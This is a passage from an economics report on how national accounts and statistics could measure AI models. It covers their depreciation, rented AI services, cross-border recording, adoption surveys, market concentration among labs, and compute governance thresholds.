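Whether a model repays its training cost depends on its income rather than its market share. Suppose a version costs 200 million to develop and initially earns 10 million a week after running costs. If the market is not growing and the version's income falls by 7 percent a week, as the market shares of frontier versions do, it will earn about 143 million in total, half of it in the first ten weeks, and never repay its development cost.

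If market growth instead keeps the version's income steady, the version earns back the 200 million in 20 weeks and has earned about 690 million by the time the lab retires it after 16 months. With the same technical progress and loss of market share, a model can therefore be very profitable or fail. This may be why labs can replace models so often during a boom without running out of money, and it suggests that slower growth in demand would hurt them quickly.

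These figures are invented because there is little evidence on payback. The earlier comparison found that the whole industry's income after a year was about equal to the cost of its research computing, but that result depended heavily on an assumed profit margin. Calculating the payback of a real model would require that model's income and development cost, including its share of the cost of the experiments behind it.

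### What survives when a version retires?

When a lab retires a model, its engineers still know which training methods worked, and it can reuse its data-filtering programs and much of the same text. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the capability a developer carries into its next versions depreciates at 39 to 50 percent a year, compared with 96 percent for the versions themselves.

Sometimes a model's successor reuses its weights as well. The expensive pretraining behind Zhipu's GLM-5.2, for instance, continued to generate revenue in GLM-5.3, much as a car maker builds several models on one platform. If statisticians write off the whole cost of a version when customers move to its successor, they will depreciate shared pretraining too fast.

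Know-how can also lose value quickly because researchers change jobs and published methods help competitors as much as the lab that paid to discover them. The knowledge may be as useful to society as ever, but the lab can charge less for what it produces. Depreciation should measure this loss, since national accounts value an asset by what it is worth to its owner.

#### Learning in use

AI programs that learn may improve as people use them, according to *Digitalisation*, the UN's draft SNA chapter on AI and other digital products. Statisticians could then lower the depreciation rate, and the draft considers a long service life appropriate for many such programs. It says automatic software updates can have a similar effect.

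The Inter-secretariat Working Group on National Accounts gives the example of Stitch Fix, a company that sends customers boxes of clothes chosen by stylists with the help of an AI program. Customers keep some items and return the rest, and the program uses this record to make better choices. A version that has run for three years may therefore be worth more to the company than a new copy.

This fits recommendation systems and some industrial software, but not the models that Zhang and colleagues studied, whose weights stay fixed after release. Conversations with such a model may help its developer train a successor, but the benefit then belongs to the developer's data or to the next model. Even a program that learns can become obsolete if a rival learns faster. A long service life would be a poor default for frontier models, although the SNA puts them in the same AI category as the clothing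 program.

### Should weights, data and know-how have separate rates?

Separate depreciation rates would fit the evidence better than a single rate for all of a lab's spending. The SNA already puts software, data and research in separate asset classes, which provides most of the division needed.

| What the spending produces | Possible yearly rate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of one frontier version | About 90–96% | Lost revenue share, with and without an allowance for rising development costs |
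| Capability carried into later versions | 39–50% | Estimate by Zhang and colleagues |
| Training data | 33% | Default five-year life for data |

The middle rate is close to the top of BEA's range for research, so the existing research rates may be roughly right for a lab's know-how. The rate for data is the least reliable of the three because it was chosen for all kinds of business data. Pretrained weights that several versions share would need a rate between the first two, which nobody seems to have measured.

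AI chips need their own depreciation rate. Cloud companies depreciate them over five or six years, but investors and the companies disagree about whether the chips will last that long. Spreading the cost evenly over five years means a charge of 20 percent a year. Whoever is right, the lifespan of chips reveals little about how fast models lose value, because a chip can run models that did not exist when its owner bought it. Zhang and colleagues find no basis for spreading the cost of developing a model over the life of the chips that trained it.

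### What does the rate do to the national figures?

Estimates of spending on American research computing show how much the depreciation rate matters. Spending was an estimated $18.5 billion in 2023, $45.2 billion in 2024 and $109.6 billion in 2025. This calculation treats all of it as investment in models, ignores earlier years and price changes, and starts depreciation the year after purchase. At a rate of 33 percent a year, the stock at the end of 2024 is 45.2 + 0.67 × 18.5, or $57.6 billion. Depreciation in 2025 is 33 percent of that, or $19 billion, and the stock at the end of 2025 is 109.6 + 0.67 × 57.6, or $148 billion.

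| Depreciation rate | Stock, end of 2025 ($ billion) | Depreciation in 2025 ($ billion) | Net investment in 2025 ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 148 | 19 | 91 |
| 70% | 125 | 36 | 74 |
| 96% | 111 | 44 | 65 |

Raising the depreciation rate from 33 to 70 percent nearly doubles depreciation, but it lowers the stock by only 16 percent and net investment by 18 percent. This is because spending grew so fast that most of the stock dates from 2025, and that part has not yet depreciated under this method.

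The depreciation rate matters more once spending stops growing, and at first it affects net investment much more than the stock. If spending stays at $109.6 billion in 2026, a 33 percent rate raises depreciation to $49 billion and leaves net investment of $61 billion. At 70 percent, depreciation is $87 billion and net investment is $22 billion, which is 63 percent lower. The stock is 30 percent lower, at $147 billion instead of $209 billion. If spending then stays flat for many years, net investment falls to zero at either rate, while the stock settles at $332 billion with the 33 percent rate and $157 billion with the 70 percent rate.

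Recording no depreciation in the year of purchase is a harmless simplification for an office building, but not for an asset that can lose half its value in 12 weeks. The next table assumes that labs spend evenly over each year and that every dollar starts to depreciate on the day they spend it.

| Depreciation rate | Stock, end of 2025 ($ billion) | Net investment in 2025 ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
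| 33% | 122 | 75 |
| 70% | 73 | 43 |
| 96% | 33 | 20 |

At a depreciation rate of 96 percent, the stock is now less than a third of the figure in the first table. Net investment is 18 percent of gross investment, within the range of a seventh to a quarter that Zhang and colleagues found for model versions. An agency that adopted a fast rate but kept the usual yearly calculation could therefore overstate the stock more than one that chose a somewhat inaccurate rate but timed the calculation properly.

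Using separate depreciation rates for model versions and know-how would raise these figures again. If versions depreciate at 96 percent and know-how at 45 percent, both starting on the day of spending, then putting 20 percent of the spending into versions and the rest into know-how gives a stock of $91 billion at the end of 2025 and net investment of $55 billion. If 80 percent goes into versions, the stock is $48 billion and net investment is $28 billion.

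Denain and Wu found that final training runs took between about 10 and 23 percent of research computing at three labs, which favours the higher figures. But some experiments and synthetic data also serve only one version, so their cost should be counted as part of that version's. No developer discloses how much of its spending goes to a single version and how much goes to things that outlast it.

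## What do the accounts show when firms rent AI?

Few firms own a frontier model. Most pay a monthly subscription or a price per token, which they record as a running cost, while the developer records the model as an asset. Bontadini and colleagues estimate that worldwide sales of AI applications, access to models, development tools and AI cloud computing came to about $72 billion in 2025. Korinek and McKelvey's figure of $164 billion for the United States alone is probably larger because it includes free chatbots, while the $72 billion counts only sales.

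### When is a subscription an asset?

When a firm pays for AI per use, the accounts record the fees as intermediate consumption. The UN's draft chapter on digitalisation describes cloud computing as mainly an input into other production. But a software licence that lasts more than a year is the user's asset, even if the software runs in the provider's data centre. The UN draft applies the general rules for software to AI, so a long licence for an AI program can be an asset too.

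One-year licences that renew automatically also count as assets, for practical reasons. The Digitalization Task Team's *Measurement of Cloud Computing in National Accounts* (2023) stressed the advantages of including them. According to the Inter-secretariat Working Group on National Accounts' *Compilation Guidance for Cloud Computing*, a consultation draft, statisticians struggle to separate these licences from longer ones in their data.

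Suppose a firm sells services worth 100 a year and uses an AI program that costs 12 a year. If the firm pays monthly, its value added is 88 a year. The provider's value added is 12 if it buys nothing from other firms, so GDP is 100 a year, or 300 over three years. If the firm instead buys a three-year licence for 36, its value added is 100 a year and the provider adds 36 in the first year. GDP over the three years is then 336, although the firm uses the same program in the same way.

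This rule suits office software better than AI models. A two-year contract that lets 500 employees use a chatbot looks like a licence, but a two-year commitment to buy tokens looks more like a service, because supply on demand and metered use define cloud computing. The IMF's *Services Account*, a draft chapter of the new balance of payments manual, also notes that the SNA treats a licensed copy as the user's asset only if the user takes on all the risks and rewards of ownership. It is doubtful that the user of a hosted model does so, since the developer can replace the model during the contract. The median version on OpenRouter lasts 16 months, so a three-year licence would usually outlast the model it started with.

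If a cloud company resells access to a lab's model, its licence from the lab is the cloud company's asset, and its customers are renting. If a customer instead buys its own licence and runs the software on rented servers, the licence is the customer's asset.

Statisticians may struggle to apply any of this. In September 2025 Eurostat asked EU countries about their cloud statistics, and about half replied. The Inter-secretariat Working Group on National Accounts reports that the countries that replied had difficulty telling short contracts from long ones.

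### Renting AI to build something

A firm can also rent AI to make an asset of its own. Bontadini and colleagues separate fees for current production, such as answering customers' questions, from fees for building something durable, such as a fine-tuned model (an existing model trained further for the firm's own purposes).

Suppose a bank pays a lab 10 in a year, 7 for answering customers and 3 for fine-tuning a model that the bank will use for several years. The bank's engineers also work on the fine-tuning, and their time costs another 5. Leaving out any mark-up, the bank has made an asset worth 8. The 3 still counts as an input, but the bank's output now includes the asset, so its value added is 8 higher than if statisticians had ignored the project.

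The existing software rules already allow this, so agencies only need to find out which part of the bill went into the asset. But an invoice for tokens does not show what they were used for, and software estimates based on wages could easily miss this part of the cost, as they can with training runs.

The building category may be large. It includes an engineer's subscription to a coding assistant whenever the engineer is writing a program that the firm will keep, and programming is one of the main uses of AI on OpenRouter. Some of that code will be short-lived or written for sale, but treating all AI fees as current costs would probably miss a good deal of investment.

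### Shadow capital

For the other fees, those for current production, Bontadini and colleagues propose a correction. They treat the fee as rent on "shadow capital", meaning capital that the firm uses but doesn't own:

AI fees = user cost of AI capital × shadow capital stock

Suppose a firm pays wages of 60, earns 5 from AI capital it owns and 15 from other capital, and pays AI fees of 10.

| | As recorded | With shadow capital |
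|---|---|---|
| Wages | 60 | 60 |
| Income from AI capital | 5 | 15 |
| Income from other capital | 15 | 15 |
| Value added | 80 | 90 |
| AI capital income ÷ wages | 5/60, or 8% | 15/60, or 25% |
| Labour's share of value added | 75% | 67% |

Fees of 10 imply a shadow stock of 13.6 at the earlier example's user cost of 73.5 percent, and 28.6 at a user cost of 35 percent. The income correction doesn't depend on the user cost, so it is more reliable than the estimate of the stock.

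Economists use the ratio of AI income to wages to estimate how readily firms replace labour with AI. They measure this by the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which firms increase AI capital relative to labour when AI becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to wages. If the elasticity is above 1, AI's income rises relative to wages as AI gets cheaper. Suppose the price of AI halves relative to wages while the firm's income from its own AI stays at 5, its fees for rented AI grow from 2 to 10 and its wages stay at 60. The recorded ratio stays the same, which implies an elasticity of 1. The corrected ratio, which includes the fees, rises from 7/60 to 15/60, which implies an elasticity of 1 + ln(15/7) ÷ ln 2, or about 2.1. An economist using the recorded figures would conclude that cheaper AI leaves the division of income unchanged, when it actually reduces labour's share in this firm.

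One objection is that the accounts treat all rentals this way. Nobody says that a bakery with a leased oven has missing capital, and it is hard to see why a rented chatbot should be different.

Leaving rent out of a firm's capital income distorts comparisons over time when the firm switches from owning to renting. The omission has little effect if a firm has always rented, as with offices, but many firms are switching from software they own to services they rent. Their capital then appears to shrink even if they are using more computing than before. The UN draft acknowledges that the switch makes it harder to analyse what computing contributes to growth.

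National totals also barely change. In the example, the correction adds 10 to the user's value added and subtracts 10 from the provider's. Without it, the provider's surplus would look too large. Bontadini and colleagues accept that total value added and capital income stay about the same unless providers earn more than a normal return. If they do, the fee overstates the capital behind it. For example, if 4 of the 10 is profit from market power, only 6 pays for the use of capital, and the shadow stock at a user cost of 73.5 percent is 8.2 instead of 13.6.

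The formula also counts the whole fee as capital income, although part of it pays for the provider's staff and electricity. In Korinek and McKelvey's figures for 2025, these costs are about a tenth of the value of AI services. Removing a tenth of the fee would lower the corrected ratio from 15/60 to 14/60, a small change by comparison.

The correction is therefore useful for studying which industries use AI, but it is not a reason to revise GDP. Supply and use tables, which show what each industry buys from the others, could provide much of the same information if they had a separate line for AI services. The UN draft suggests adding such detail for cloud computing. A line for AI would show the firm's fees of 10, and economists could then decide how much of that was rent on capital.

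### One model in three countries

Suppose customers in Spain pay an American lab 100 to use its model, which runs in a data centre in Sweden. The lab's Swedish subsidiary operates the data centre, and the lab sends it 60 to cover its costs. The amounts come from an example by the Inter-secretariat Working Group on National Accounts, which describes two ways of recording the payments.

| | By where the computing happens | By who pays whom |
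|---|---|---|
| Spain | Imports 100 from Sweden | Imports 100 from the United States |
| Sweden | Exports 100, pays dividends of 40 to the United States | Exports 60 to the United States |
| United States | Receives dividends of 40 | Exports 100, imports 60 |

The choice moves GDP between countries. Exports minus imports are 100 for Sweden and zero for the United States by location, but 60 for Sweden and 40 for the United States by payment. National income is the same in both columns because dividends count towards the income of the country that receives them.

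For raw computing, the Working Group prefers the location method in principle but recommends following payments in practice, because providers shift work between data centres so often that even they may not know where a job ran. For software delivered over the internet, it recommends attributing the service to the company that signed the contract. Access to a model fits that category best, so Spain would record an import from the United States. This also seems right in principle, because the location method credits Sweden with the whole service, although some of the 40 is a return on a model that an American company owns.

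Recording the fee according to the contract can also give odd results. If the Spanish customer chose a data centre in Madrid, Spain would still record the full fee as an import, even though the computing took place in Spain.

The accounts record investment in the country where the asset's owner is based. The model is part of the American capital stock, and the servers are Swedish investment if the subsidiary owns them. Spain records investment only if its customers hold licences of more than a year, in which case it records both an import and an asset. Spanish trade figures alone would not show whether the licences are that long, because the standard trade categories in the IMF draft do not distinguish long licences from short ones. A more detailed classification is meant to help national accountants tell them apart.

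The trade categories also overlap. The same draft lists chatbots under computer services but puts chatbots that summarise information or translate under information services, so a general-purpose chatbot fits both categories. If a foreign cloud company pays the lab for the right to distribute the lab's model, the payment falls under a third category, charges for the use of intellectual property.

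Billing arrangements can inflate the figures further. Some cloud companies invoice customers from Luxembourg. If the 100 passes through a billing office there on its way to the United States, total recorded exports rise from 160 to 260, but no country's current account balance changes.

#### Moving the model to a low-tax country

If the lab sold the model to its Irish subsidiary for 200, the United States would record an export of 200, because the IMF draft classes sales of software originals as computer services. It would also record investment of minus 200 for the disposal of the asset, so its GDP would not change that year.

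Afterwards, the Irish subsidiary signs the contracts, receives the 100 and pays Sweden 60. The remaining 40 a year counts towards Irish GDP instead of American GDP. American national income falls only by any tax the subsidiary pays in Ireland, because the parent still owns the profits. The model is no longer counted in the American stock of produced assets, but its value is included in the parent's shareholding in the Irish subsidiary. In Spain's figures, its firms appear to have switched from American to Irish AI suppliers, although no engineers or servers have moved.

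This already happens with other computer services. The Inter-secretariat Working Group on National Accounts cites a finding that Ireland and the Netherlands accounted for 2 percent of the OECD's GDP but 53 percent of its computer services exports in 2016. The group attributes this gap to companies that relocate intellectual property and manipulate the prices their subsidiaries charge each other.

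Statisticians can keep the model in the American accounts if they conclude that the parent is still its economic owner, meaning the one that bears the risks and receives the benefits. But identifying the economic owner inside a multinational is the hardest part. The IMF draft advises checking unusually large payments between affiliates for signs that they are disguised dividends, such as big swings that do not match any change in the services provided.

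BEA surveyed American multinationals about cloud computing in 2019 and 2024, with limited success. Few answered, and some that sold no cloud services reported revenue from operations they had merely moved to the cloud.

### How many firms and workers use AI?

Economists can learn little from trade and investment figures about how widely AI has spread, so they mostly rely on surveys of users. The main American surveys differ in their questions and respondents.

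In its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, the Census Bureau asks firms whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. Brookings reports that about 18 percent said yes in December 2025, and just under 22 percent expected to use it within six months. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) reports Census figures that put the share of businesses using AI at a quarter, and at more than 60 percent among computing and publishing firms.

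In the fourth quarter of 2025, nearly 26 percent of workers told Gallup they used AI daily or several times a week, and another 19 percent said they used it at least sometimes during the year. By the third quarter of 2026, 53 percent of employees used AI at work at least a few times a year and 16 percent used it daily, according to Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026).

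Surveys can correctly find that a quarter of firms and half of employees use AI. Gallup counts someone who used AI once or twice last spring, while the Census question covers two weeks. The manager who fills in the Census form may also not know that an employee uses a chatbot. Large firms also adopt AI more often than small ones. In a Census survey of 850,000 firms, fewer than 6 percent used AI regularly in 2018, but the figure was 18 percent when firms were weighted by number of employees. The weighted figure counts every employee of a firm that used AI, so it doesn't show what share of workers used AI themselves.

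None of these questions measures how much AI a firm uses. A dental practice that drafts one letter a fortnight with AI and a software company that runs thousands of agents each count as one AI user. Surveys could ask firms how much they spent on AI services. The Inter-secretariat Working Group on National Accounts includes a similar question in its sample questionnaire, about yearly spending on cloud services from abroad.

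### An index built from providers' records

Brookings proposes a Generative AI Intensity Index based on providers' existing billing records. Each provider would report how much AI its customers used, by industry and region. Statisticians would convert the figures into a common unit, the "normalized token equivalent", and combine them with the surveys. The index could appear much sooner than national accounts data, without giving firms new forms to fill in.

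To protect customers, providers would remove names and add up the figures before sharing them, but this may not be enough. If a county has only one hospital, the county's total for hospitals reveals that hospital's use. Statistical agencies normally withhold such figures, but each provider would see only its own customers, so somebody would have to check the combined data before publication.

The index could also reveal providers' confidential sales. If two labs supplied nearly all the AI that law firms use, each could subtract its own tokens from the published total and learn how much its rival sold. Publishing totals only for broad industries would reduce this risk, but the index would lose the detail that makes it attractive.

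Comparing token counts is the harder problem, because different models divide the same text into different numbers of tokens, and an image has no natural equivalent in text. Newer models also write longer answers, so an index of raw tokens could more than double in a year even if firms kept asking the same questions. Weighting tokens by price would give more weight to expensive models, but the index would then fall when prices did. Weighting them by capability would raise the same difficulties as adjusting prices for quality. Brookings suggests that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology could set rules for counting and reporting tokens. Such rules would make providers' figures consistent, but they could not determine how much text an image should count as.

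The billing records can also place AI use in the wrong industry. Suppose a law firm subscribes to a contract-checking program from a software company that buys tokens from a lab. The lab bills the software company, so the index would count the law firm's use as the software industry's. The index would also miss firms that run open-weight models on their own machines.

The index would therefore be more reliable for tracking short-term changes than for comparing industries. If insurers suddenly bought many more tokens, and no new model or change in pricing explained the jump, that would be good evidence that they were using more AI. Statisticians could make the index easier to interpret by publishing spending alongside tokens.

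### The productivity J-curve

Widespread use of AI may not raise measured productivity at first, because firms usually have to redesign jobs, retrain staff and change their procedures before AI helps much. Official accounts mostly leave out this kind of investment, but the research database EU KLEMS & INTANProd includes as much of it as possible, according to Bontadini and colleagues.

Suppose a firm has 100 workers and sells output worth 100 a year. It starts renting AI for 5 a year and takes ten workers, whose time is worth 10, off their normal jobs for a year to reorganise the business around it. During that year, the firm uses the AI only for the reorganisation.

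| | Before | Year of reorganisation | Year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 100 | 90 | 115 |
| AI fees | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Measured value added | 100 | 85 | 110 |
| Unrecorded investment | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| Value added including it | 100 | 100 | 110 |

The number of workers never changes, so measured productivity falls 15 percent and then rises 29 percent. Economists call this dip and recovery the productivity J-curve, after its shape on a graph. If statisticians counted the reorganisation as investment, productivity would be flat in the first year and rise 10 percent in the second. Part of that 10 percent would be a return on the 15 the firm invested, which standard figures wrongly include in multifactor productivity.

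The dip in measured productivity growth comes from an increase in unrecorded investment, not from its level. If the firm kept ten workers on reorganisation every year, measured productivity would stay too low, but its growth rate would soon return to normal. AI could prolong the dip if each new generation of models led firms to assign more staff to redesigning their work.

The J-curve also makes wage and income data harder to use. Bontadini and colleagues point out that firms can't fully replace labour with cheaper AI until they have reorganised, so early estimates of the elasticity of substitution will understate the long-run effect.

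However, a dip in productivity is not evidence that gains will follow. If the reorganisation had failed, the first year's figures would have been the same, but value added in the second year might have been 95. An index of AI use would also be the same whether the reorganisation succeeded or failed, because the firm buys the same amount of AI in both cases. Asking firms how many hours their staff spend redesigning work would at least show how much they were investing, but not whether the investment would succeed.

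## What would better figures show about concentration?

An AI developer's large profit may be what economists call rent, the excess income a company earns by charging far more than its costs because it has few competitors. It may also be an ordinary return on models that the developer paid for in earlier years but never recorded as assets. Economists need an estimate of the developer's capital to tell the two apart.

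### One lab, three profits

Suppose a developer starts the year with models worth 50, has revenue of 100, spends 60 on training and has other costs of 40. Economic profit is what remains after subtracting depreciation and a normal return on capital, assumed here to be 10 percent. This example ignores price changes.

| | Training expensed | Capitalised, 50% depreciation | Capitalised, 90% depreciation |
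|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Other costs | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Training spending | 60 | – | – |
| Return on models worth 50 | – | 5 | 5 |
| Depreciation | – | 25 | 45 |
| Profit | 0 | 30 | 10 |

The depreciation rate therefore determines how much of the lab's income looks like rent. The table slightly overstates the effect of the rate, because a faster rate would also have reduced the opening stock. If the lab spent 40 last year and 20 the year before, its stock is 50 at a rate of 50 percent but only 42 at 90 percent. Economic profit at the 90 percent rate is then 18. At the American software rate of 33 percent, it is 37.

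Expensing hides the rent in this example because the lab spends more on new models than a year's use of the old ones costs. When spending slows, expensing overstates the rent. If the lab had cut training to 20, its profit with training expensed would be 40, while its economic profit would still be 30 or 10. A regulator who relied on company accounts could miss rent during a boom and exaggerate it afterwards.

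Even an economic profit of 30 may not last. If the lab has to keep spending 60 a year to hold its revenue at 100, and its capital stock depreciates at 50 percent a year, that stock settles at 120. Depreciation is then 60 and the required return is 12, so the lab makes an economic loss of 12.

The depreciation rate also depends on competition, since models lose most of their revenue share to rivals' newer models. If rivals fell behind, a model would earn revenue for longer, and its true depreciation rate might drop from 90 to 50 percent. An agency that kept using 90 percent would report an economic profit of 10 when the lab's true economic profit was 30.

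### The dispute over markups

Economists have long argued over how much of the profit in the wider economy is rent. *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications* (De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger, 2020) found that the average American markup, the percentage by which a firm's price exceeds the cost of producing one more unit, rose from 21 percent in 1980 to 61 percent in 2016. The median firm's markup did not change. The increase came from firms with very high markups and from a shift of sales towards them.

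Companies do not report the cost of one more unit, so the economists inferred markups from listed companies' accounts:

markup = output elasticity × sales ÷ spending on a variable input

The elasticity is the percentage by which output rises when a firm uses 1 percent more of the input. The main estimates use the cost of goods sold as the input, which covers the direct costs of production. If a firm has sales of 100, direct costs of 60 and an elasticity of 0.85, the formula gives 1.42, or a markup of 42 percent. If the firm's accountants move 10 of those costs to overheads and the elasticity stays the same, the markup rises to 70 percent.

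By this kind of measure, an AI lab can have a huge markup and still make an operating loss, as Anthropic did in the first half of 2026.

An early reply on the economics website ProMarket (2018) found that the rise in markups largely disappears if overheads count as a variable cost. Karabarbounis and Neiman (2018), in *Accounting for Factorless Income*, found the same, and suggested that firms might have reclassified costs, outsourced work or started using more intangibles. But if overheads include the cost of building software or a brand, they are partly investment, so treating them all as a variable cost is also wrong. De Loecker and colleagues had checked whether markups were merely covering higher overheads, and found that profits after overheads and capital costs still rose from about 1 percent of sales to 8 percent.

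In a later comment on the original paper, Benkard, Miller and Yurukoglu (2026) found that its code dropped 27 percent of the observations, which the paper did not mention. About two-thirds of the dropped observations lacked a separate figure for overheads. With the observations restored and financial firms excluded, the average markup rose only from just under 30 percent in the mid-1980s to about 35 percent in 2016, and markups within existing firms fell on average. The original authors replied that outliers among drug makers explained the difference, but the result barely changed when Benkard and colleagues removed that whole industry.

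De Loecker and Eeckhout still conclude in *The Macroeconomics of Market Power* that markups have risen. Baker and Scott Morton defend the broader finding that market power has grown, citing several kinds of evidence. Both sides of the data dispute find that sales have shifted towards firms with high markups, but the size of the average increase in markups is much less certain.

### How much of the profit is a return on missing capital?

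Crouzet and Eberly (2023) used stock market values to study this question in *Rents and Intangible Capital*. If investors value a firm at 300 and its recorded capital is 100, the other 200 looks like the value of future rents. But if the firm also owns unrecorded intangibles worth 80, only 120 remains unexplained.

Crouzet and Eberly asked why American firms had invested so little since 1990 although investors valued them so highly. When they counted only research as intangible capital, intangibles explained about 40 percent of the gap between investment and valuation. When they also counted organisation capital, the value of a firm's ways of working, in listed companies, intangibles explained two-thirds of the gap by 2015, and the estimate of rents as a share of value added roughly halved.

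Rents did not disappear, however. In technology and healthcare, rents earned on the intangibles themselves made up the largest part of the gap. Fully counting model capital would therefore probably reduce estimates of AI developers' rents without eliminating them.

Karabarbounis and Neiman studied "factorless income", the part of national income left after subtracting workers' pay and the estimated cost of capital. Suppose an economy has value added of 100, pays workers 60 and uses capital of 300 at an estimated yearly cost of 10 percent. The remaining 10 could be profit, a return on 100 of unrecorded capital, or part of the cost of the recorded capital, if that cost is really 13.3 percent a year.

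They doubted that it was all profit, because profits would then have moved closely with interest rates and been higher in the 1960s and 1970s than they are now. Missing capital could plausibly explain recent decades, but before 1970 it would have had to make up nearly 60 percent of the whole capital stock. They preferred the third explanation, that firms' cost of capital had diverged from the interest rate on government bonds, though they could not say why it had.

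This explanation matters for AI because training a frontier model is risky. If investors in the lab above required a return of 30 percent instead of 10, its economic profit would fall from 30 to 20 at the slower depreciation rate and from 10 to zero at the faster one. Even with perfect data on training costs, economists would still disagree about how much of the lab's income was a reward for risk.

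### Which company is the largest?

Comparing companies' shares avoids some of these problems, but the answer depends on what economists count. The table compares OpenAI and Anthropic. A run rate is recent revenue extrapolated to a full year, and an H100 is an Nvidia chip that serves as a unit of computing capacity.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Anthropic's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue run rate, end of 2025 | $21 billion | $9 billion | 30% |
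| Research computing, 2025 | about $8 billion | $4.1 billion | about 33% |
| Computing capacity used, December 2025 | 1.74 million H100s | 1.19 million H100s | 41% |
| Revenue run rate, summer 2026 | over $40 billion | $65 billion | about 62% |
| Revenue run rate, autumn 2026 | about $70 billion | $81 billion | 54% |

The run rates up to the summer come from *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). For the autumn, Anthropic's figure comes from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) and OpenAI's from Parekh. The capacity figures are Epoch AI's median estimates. The figure for OpenAI's research computing is a rough one, half of the 2025 computing budget implied by Epoch AI's estimates.

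OpenAI led on every measure for 2025, but Anthropic had overtaken it in revenue by mid-2026. OpenAI probably still spent more, since its planned $50 billion of computing for 2026 was well over twice Anthropic's pace in the first half of the year. A measure of model capital based on costs would therefore probably still have ranked OpenAI first, despite the change in revenue.

Revenue shares also depend on how economists define the market. Bontadini and colleagues estimate that worldwide sales in 2025 were $20 billion for access to models and $19 billion for AI applications. A lab that sold $10 billion of model access would have half of the first market but only 26 percent of the two combined. If economists also included development tools and AI cloud computing, its share would fall to 14 percent.

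Data on usage are even scarcer. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has around one billion users, so it would probably rank well ahead of Anthropic by users, despite having lower revenue. Shares on OpenRouter leave out most users and can change within weeks. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) notes that market shares are hard to obtain and instead looks at which developers offer the best performance for a given price. The number of such developers rose from two to eight in three years, and a developer usually keeps its place for only a few months.

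No agency publishes figures for each company's model capital. The OECD's preliminary estimates of investment in developing AI come closest, but they combine individual companies' model training costs into national totals. These costs include computing, improving algorithms and post-training.

Even with company figures, the ranking of labs by model capital could depend on the depreciation rate. Suppose one lab has spent 30 a year on models for three years, and a newcomer has spent 40, all of it this year. If depreciation starts the year after the spending, the newcomer's share of their combined model capital is 39 percent with a depreciation rate of 33 percent a year, and 55 percent with a rate of 90 percent.

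### Why a company can own many chips and few models

Ownership of computing is highly concentrated and becoming more so. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google holds about a quarter of the capacity sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*. These estimates are based on company disclosures, analysts' estimates and capital spending, so they are less reliable than a survey of owners would be.

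OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the computing hardware they use, but they own the models they train on it. Suppose a cloud company owns 100 chips, uses 10 for its own models and rents 90 to a lab. If each chip produces models of the same value, the cloud company owns all the chips but only a tenth of the model capital.

Even Google's share of chips is a poor guide to its share of models because, according to Epoch AI, the company divides its chips among Google DeepMind, other internal uses and cloud customers. SpaceX, which has its own AI lab, also rents capacity to Anthropic and Google. A company's share of chips can therefore rise while its share of models falls.

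Contracts for future computing could give Anthropic and OpenAI a large share of future capacity without making them owners of the chips. Anthropic has $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, and expects to incur about half of that by the end of 2030. Parekh puts OpenAI's commitments at $750 billion.

Owners of chips may still have power over labs that rent from them. The OECD warns that companies active in both cloud computing and AI models can favour their own products, even while model prices are falling. *Concentrating intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2025) finds fierce competition among model developers but also economies of scale that could concentrate the market later. An index of model shares alone would leave out much of this risk.

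### The figures an agency may have to withhold

Statistical agencies could ask labs about revenue, training costs and computing, but they would face the same confidentiality problem as with an index of AI use. When an industry has only a few labs, even a total can reveal too much about one of them.

Suppose three labs invest 50, 40 and 4 in models, and an agency publishes the total of 94. The second lab can subtract its own 40 and learn that the largest lab invested at most 54, which is only 8 percent above the true figure. If the agency's rule requires such estimates to be off by at least 10 percent, it has to withhold the total. If the third lab had invested 30 instead of 4, the same subtraction would give 80, and the agency could publish the total.

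As the largest labs account for more of the industry's spending, it becomes easier to estimate what each spent from the total, so the agency is most likely to withhold the figures when the industry is highly concentrated. It may also have to withhold related figures. If it published total software investment of 500 and non-AI software investment of 406, anyone could work out the withheld AI figure of 94.

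Publishing an index instead of a total doesn't necessarily solve the problem. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a standard measure of concentration, adds up the squares of firms' percentage shares. If an industry has only two firms and the index is 5,800, their shares must be 70 and 30 percent, because 70² + 30² = 5,800. The index also doesn't show which firm leads, since it would still be 5,800 if the two firms swapped shares.

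Researchers can sometimes work with confidential data in secure facilities. De Loecker and colleagues analysed restricted Census data at a centre in Boston, which checked their results for confidential information before releasing them. Economists could use the same arrangement to calculate each lab's economic profit under several depreciation rates, but there are so few labs that even averages might fail the check.

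An agency could ask the labs for permission to publish their figures, or combine the figures of enough labs to protect each one's data. Bontadini and colleagues want economists to separate frontier developers from other firms, because a few developers make most of the investment in models and therefore dominate industry figures on profits and pay. A combined figure for frontier developers would help economists do this. It could also show whether these developers earned more than a normal return as a group, though part of any excess might come from treating users' fees as producers' income. But it could not show which lab earned the excess, or whether one lab was gaining on the others.

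## Could economic statistics help govern computing power?

Compute governance rules use the computing power behind AI to decide which developers must report to the authorities, test their models or obtain a licence. Computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do, but developers know roughly how much they will use before training starts, when there is no model to test. Regulators therefore want much of the same information as statisticians about chips, training runs and the companies that pay for them. Statistics could help regulators set and update computing thresholds, but they are far too coarse to identify a dangerous training run.

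### What do the current rules count?

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. A model with such capabilities is classified as a systemic risk. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk if its capabilities are equivalent. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives a lower threshold, 10²³ operations, for counting as a general-purpose model.

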